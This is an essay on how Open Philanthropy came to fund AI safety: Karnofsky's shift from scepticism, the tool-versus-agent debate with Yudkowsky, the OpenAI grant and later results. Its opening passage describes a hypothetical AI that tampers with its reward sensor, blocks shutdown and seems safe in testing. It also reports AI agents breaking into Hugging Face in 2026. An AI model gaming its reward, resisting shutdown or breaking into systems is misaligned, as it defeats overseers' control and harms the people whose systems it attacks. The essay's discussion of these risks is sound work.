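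His example began with a program made by the AI company DeepMind, which learned to play Atari video games by trying to raise its score, or "reward". Playing well was the only way it could get more reward. A far more capable system acting in the real world might instead alter the sensor that measured its reward so that the reading was always at its maximum, then stop anyone from switching it off or undoing the change. This would be a correct solution under the mathematics of its training, but not the one its designers wanted. The system might not try this until it could model the world well enough to succeed, so it could seem safe in testing and go wrong in use. Researchers could start looking for a design that pursued the intended goal rather than the reward signal.

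The first of these replies depends on the same 20-year estimate as the case for importance, so a reader who rejects the estimate has less reason to accept either. The reward example does not depend on timing, but it assumes that future systems will still learn from rewards. Karnofsky also argued that funding particular projects could increase the number of technically able people thinking about the risks, even if the projects themselves came to nothing.

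In the months before the post, staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not already know well for their reactions, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the subject, which fits Karnofsky's 2014 guess that the field had neglected the danger.

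He ended the post with several reservations. His forecast was highly debatable, and advisers and friends might have reinforced his views. It might be futile to plan for something so distant and poorly understood, and catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent. He also feared that publicity would encourage exaggerated reporting, which would lead to regulation before anyone knew what to regulate.

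### What the early grants achieved

Most of the evidence on results comes from the funder itself. Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports fairly modest results from the first grant. About eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without the funder's money, and after a year six of those had gone fairly well. The whole competition had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, but Musk was already paying for most of it, so the funder thought its own effect on that number was probably small. Lempel thought the money was well spent but was less sure that his time had been. Staff had also grown more worried that researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway.

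There was some sign that public money was following private money, as Russell had described in 2014. He persuaded the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals, and Open Philanthropy believed the NSF's programme director had approached him partly because of the open letter. Staff also had the impression that press coverage of AI risk was becoming more accurate, though they could not say how much the competition had helped.

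Open Philanthropy made larger grants in 2017, including $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Karnofsky's fallback argument, that funding would bring more people into the field, is the best supported. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, who wrote the letter, discloses in it that his wife recently joined the MATS staff.

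The funder's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These figures measure activity, not how much safer AI has become. Some of the growth would surely have happened without the early grants, because AI improved and drew more people to the subject.

Berger's letter also lends some support to the old argument for waiting. He writes that more capable AI made safety experiments more tractable in early 2025, which suggests that some technical work was easier to do later. But he adds that the main shortages at that time were money and trained people. Money can arrive quickly, while training researchers takes years, so the early grants look more useful as preparation than for solving the technical problems in advance.

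### The OpenAI grant

The most disputed early grant went to OpenAI, which was building advanced AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years and that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on safety. It disclosed that Amodei and another of its advisers, Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

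Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI's main gain was endorsement as a safety project. Other critics have objected that OpenAI sped up AI development and added to the excitement around it, leaving less time to prepare.

Karnofsky answered that objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel reports in *Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky agreed faster progress is bad if everything else stays the same. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things, and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

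A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that OpenAI had been happy to have Open Philanthropy join but did not need it to. If so, the money itself probably did little to speed up AI. That does not answer Hoffman, because OpenAI may still have valued the endorsement. The same commenter said that Karnofsky had pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what difference any one board member makes. The grant's benefits are therefore about as hard to establish as its harms.

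### What became of geoengineering

Geoengineering, which Berger had ranked second, stopped being a main priority in 2015 without any published finding against it. While it was still a relatively high priority, Open Philanthropy approved $500,000 for a group that was bringing experts from developing countries into discussions of how to govern the technology. Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative* records that the funder then decided to focus on biosecurity and AI.

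In March 2015, Open Philanthropy saw much the same obstacle in geoengineering and AI, since few people worked on either. A geoengineering specialist would have had to build up the field and find people who wanted funding, and staff were unsure that this was wise. In AI, the conference and Musk's gift had already started that work.

The funder kept making occasional grants. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"* includes $2 million in 2017 for the same group, which later became the Degrees Initiative, and $7 million in 2021. The 2021 grant paid for research in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy's *The Degrees Initiative* still described the governance of solar geoengineering as largely neglected by philanthropists and governments.

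## What Karnofsky and Berger later said they had got wrong

In September 2016, four months after making the case for work on AI risk, Karnofsky described how he had gone from a sceptic of such work to an advocate in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He gave the details in a much longer personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He was mostly looking back at his own opinions between 2007 and 2012, not judging Berger's ranking, and he quoted his 2014 note in Berger's post as a step in that change.

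### The argument from silence

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who admired MIRI. He never thought the subject absurd. In a GiveWell (2010) post, he wrote of "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think MIRI was a good place to give money. He also felt unqualified to judge its central claim that the value alignment problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI system's goals match human values, was urgent and that almost everyone was ignoring it.

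So he judged the claim by who supported it. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is to have a community of recognised experts.
2. The experts on AI did not endorse MIRI's arguments.
3. The best explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to publish them.

He concluded that MIRI was probably wrong, even if he could not say where. This is a sensible way for an outsider to think about most subjects. The third step is the weak one, because silence can have other causes, which Russell described to GiveWell in 2014.

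The second step was also not entirely secure. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI supporter, quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google. Looks had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, however annoying it was to admit that he was right. But this good-humoured remark was not an endorsement of a detailed argument, and Karnofsky kept asking for clear statements on the record.

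### Tools and agents

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found the experts' missing counterargument. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (MIRI's old name) distinguished two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both work out which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

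Karnofsky believed that nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to, so he expected advanced AI to do the same. A very capable tool might help people design a safe agent, which would make MIRI's early theories redundant. He thought agents were dangerous. Even if MIRI built one with goals it believed were harmless, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the reasoning, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He objected that MIRI was encouraging people to build agents.

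No MIRI supporter had given Karnofsky a good reason to expect AI systems to be agents rather than tools, while friends in technical jobs outside MIRI's circle often found the idea of AI as a tool intuitive. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, read a draft and accepted that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or had no clear published answer.

Later that year, Yudkowsky argued that "just show people the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. Suppose a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that it will cure cancer. Nobody can check the prediction by reading the sequence, so the designers have to tell the system what counts as a good explanation, and the system may then find bad ways of meeting that standard. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and a system built to make accurate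 predictions replies that he will soon die of it. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also observed that plenty of software acts without asking anyone. Cars adjust their own stability control, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

Another part of Yudkowsky's reply weakened Karnofsky's inference more. He listed prominent AI researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had not seen tools as the obvious solution. The leading AI textbook discussed the risk for three and a half pages without proposing tools. If experts had been quietly relying on the tool argument, some of them would probably have mentioned it. Karnofsky therefore had evidence against his guess in 2012, but he did not abandon the guess until after 2014.

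### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on AI professionally. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's subject, or afraid that discussing it would make them look unserious, but had no particular reason to dismiss the danger.

The biggest change followed the 2014 publication of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Russell agreed publicly that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool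 argument.

His friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This is the strongest evidence on his list, because people cannot be holding back a rebuttal to an argument they have never heard. But it is second-hand, and he did not record how many colleagues his friends meant. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 then convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

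Technical progress played a smaller part. Karnofsky thought reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind DeepMind's Atari player, might make agents much easier to build than tools. Deep learning stores what a system has learned in a huge number of numerical settings, and nobody can easily work out the system's reasons from them. The kind of tool he had in mind needed to show its reasoning clearly so that a person could catch a bad plan. In 2012 he had considered both difficulties possible but unlikely.

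By early 2015 he had also abandoned the first step of his old argument. He now thought that no mainstream field, academic or otherwise, was the natural home of expertise on AI risk. The subject mixes technical and social questions, does not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and does not belong to any one branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

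That explains the silence well, and it fits Dietterich's doubts in 2014 about whether AI researchers had special insight. But if the people who have thought longest about a danger took it up because it worried them, a funder who relies on them will hear a one-sided account. Shulman had given GiveWell much the same warning about the literature on catastrophic risks.

### Two wider changes

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about effective altruists, or at least those who had introduced him to AI risk. He had enjoyed their company but had thought that they drew extraordinary conclusions from thin arguments and had achieved little. His example was *Astronomical Waste*, a roughly five-page essay in which Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk.

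By 2016 Karnofsky thought effective altruists had been early and perceptive about AI. He had got to know staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute and found that at least some had investigated their subjects in depth. Open Philanthropy's own criteria had also led it to farm animal welfare and biosecurity, which effective altruists already favoured. He took this agreement as a sign that their enthusiasm for a cause predicted whether he would find it promising. But several of Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers came from the same movement, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no ties to it.

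He also changed his mind about the importance of feedback loops, in which people repeatedly try something, see how it goes and adjust. He had once been pessimistic about any project without them. This had counted heavily against AI, because preparing for a technology that does not exist offers very few. Then he read about the history of philanthropy and science, and found more successes from long-range planning than he expected. Bell Labs, for example, had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He was also struck by Jeremy Bentham, the pioneer of utilitarianism, who concluded from fairly simple principles that slavery should be abolished and women should have equal rights, long before most people accepted either.

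Such examples may be misleading because history remembers the planners who succeeded. Karnofsky replied that many of the successes came from a handful of the largest foundations, so they were unlikely to be the lucky few among a great many attempts. That is a fair answer for foundations but a weaker one for thinkers, since Bentham is famous partly for views that later generations came to share. Karnofsky admitted that he had not kept good records of his historical reading, so nobody can count the failures he came across.

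Karnofsky decided to treat strange but important ideas differently in future. He would be slower to count a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against them, and more willing to listen when the relevant effective altruists took them seriously. He would spend more time investigating them, and would need less proof to conclude that people had ignored an idea without refuting it. But he would still investigate thoroughly before funding one.

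### How far the evidence supports him

The absence of a rebuttal removed a reason to dismiss MIRI's arguments, but it didn't show that they were right. Suppose Karnofsky had begun by thinking it 50 percent likely that experts had a strong unpublished rebuttal, and that the publicity around *Superintelligence* would have had an 80 percent chance of bringing out any such rebuttal. After hearing nothing, he should put the chance of a hidden rebuttal at 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. On those figures, he was right to change his mind about the experts. But he still had to judge the arguments on their merits, since an argument can be wrong before anyone has worked out why. The case for making AI a priority therefore had to rest on other things, such as the 20-year estimate.

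Karnofsky also drew broad rules mainly from one example, AI. He cited others, including Bentham and the funder's work on immigration and land use, but AI was the idea he had personally rejected and then accepted. In 2016 he conceded that even AI was "far from a settled case". To know how much to trust strange ideas from effective altruists, one would want to know how many of them had failed on investigation.

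An outside critic later said he had made the same mistake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls attending a 2015 effective altruism conference as a journalist and finding that AI dominated it. He wrote an article for the news site Vox saying he feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract the movement from the world's poorest people and from animals. Eleven years later, he thinks he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock.

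This suggests that Karnofsky's inference was a natural one, but it is not independent support for his new rules, since Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving. The people he names from the conference include Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. He admits that he has forgotten others he met there, and people are more likely to remember those who succeeded. He also points to the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. He credits the people he met with seeing that AI would matter enormously, but does not claim they were right about how dangerous it would be.

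### Friends and advisers

Karnofsky's social life may also help explain his change of mind. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute, and his closest technical advisers were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that this had influenced him, but called it a relatively minor factor. He wrote that most of his other housemates, like him, sympathised with the movement but were not closely tied to it.

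Karnofsky's advisers disagreed with parts of MIRI's case. In October 2013 he brought Amodei and Steinhardt to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records him explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained about MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt doubted that developers had to build safety into a system from the ground up. Amodei doubted that using perception software whose inner workings nobody understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous. However, everyone at the meeting thought the subject worth discussing, and someone who thought it a waste of time would have had little reason to come.

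Karnofsky gave his general answer in April 2016 in *Hits-Based Giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy. He expected a few enormous successes to account for much of the good a funder does. The people who shared his values most closely were often his friends, so refusing advice from friends could mean missing one of those successes. As precautions, he said staff should tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments, understand the main issues for themselves and consult colleagues without such ties. He also thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with the funder.

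These are reasonable precautions, but disclosing friendships to decision-makers is less useful when the person with the friendships is also the person in charge. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the funder generally stopped publishing disclosures of such ties in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

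The best check from outside Karnofsky's circle was 25 conversations that staff held with AI researchers in early 2016. Open Philanthropy had specifically looked for critics, and about three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most of those who had a view broadly supported the plans. But they may have been polite because the foundation was about to fund research in their field, and some of the likeliest critics had declined to talk. Karnofsky said the conversations had made him only slightly more positive. The 2016 AI Impacts survey is better evidence because its respondents were not reacting to a funder's plans, and the risk they reported makes it unlikely that the field had quietly refuted the danger.

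### Whether he should have seen it sooner

Karnofsky did not think he had made a careless mistake. He asked himself whether he could easily have changed his mind faster, had misunderstood the basic logic, or had been avoiding people of low status, but none of these felt true to him. He had discussed the arguments at length with their defenders, and he changed his mind because of new evidence. He granted that others had educated themselves better with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him.

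Karnofsky is probtoo easy on himself about the timing. He considered the experts' silence the most important fact about MIRI, and he could easily have found out what it meant by asking a range of AI researchers for their objections. GiveWell did not begin its investigation until January 2014. In his defence, AI lay outside GiveWell's remit until it announced GiveWell Labs in September 2011, and he did most of his early thinking about MIRI in his own time. He also had reasons for doubting MIRI that had nothing to do with AI. In 2009, for instance, it lost $118,803 to theft, when its budget for the year was $541,080. Such problems were a reasonable ground for not funding MIRI, but they had no bearing on whether the danger from AI was real.

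### Berger's different mistake

Berger spent most of the next decade on other causes. He first researched new ones, then ran the funder's work on US policy, and later oversaw all its giving for global health and wellbeing. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, published in March 2026, which links to his 2014 survey, he wrote that he had been glad his colleagues worked on AI but "initially skeptical that this work was as important or tractable as they thought".

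He also described a much longer-lasting habit of half expecting rapid progress in AI to slow down, even though he had begun each of the past few years telling himself that it would not necessarily do so. Colleagues and others who expected very capable AI soon had made better predictions than he had. As evidence, he cited the research group METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. That length had risen from seconds to hours in about six years. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, though he noted that expecting a trend to continue is also how financial bubbles form.

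Karnofsky and Berger describe different errors, and it is easy to make either one without the other. Karnofsky misread what other people's silence meant, and had corrected this by 2015. Berger underestimated AI, and was still doing so years after Open Philanthropy had made it a priority.

Berger's explanation does not quite fit his own survey. He had ranked AI third more because he deferred to unworried researchers than because he doubted that machines would improve quickly. Karnofsky was then giving up a similar inference. Faster progress makes the danger more pressing if it is real, but it is only indirect evidence that those researchers were wrong about it.

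Berger came nearer to that point in September 2026, when he told the news outlet Semafor that the early bets on AI "look quite prescient" and that his colleagues' predictions were coming true. In July a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In 2012 Karnofsky had not expected this kind of system to become the norm. According to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and given it $36 million the previous November. As chief executive, Berger has an obvious interest in calling the bets prescient, but the attack is at least evidence of how agents behave in practice, while METR measured only their capabilities.

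Berger also told Smith how the funder had justified its interest in AI about ten years earlier: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". Taken alone, this sounds like an argument Karnofsky had twice rejected. In 2012 MIRI's supporters often told him that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a term from MIRI itself. In the standard story, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However little you believe him, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. MIRI's leaders rejected such reasoning too.

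In 2016 Karnofsky explained why he thought the case for AI was different. He wrote that being unable to prove a probability is very low is no reason to call it reasonably high. His 20-year estimate came from an investigation that could have produced a lower number, and he felt able to tell a 10 percent chance from a 5 percent one, which nobody can do with one in a billion and one in a trillion.

Karnofsky's defence depends on the size of the probability, but Berger gave no figure. Karnofsky's *Hits-Based Giving* uses the example of a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, which is worth as much on average as preventing 500 for certain. With a chance of one in a billion, the grant would have to prevent 500 billion deaths to be worth the same, several times the number of people who have ever lived. Berger may only have meant something less likely than not, since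 Karnofsky had also described AI in 2016 as a low-probability, high-impact cause.
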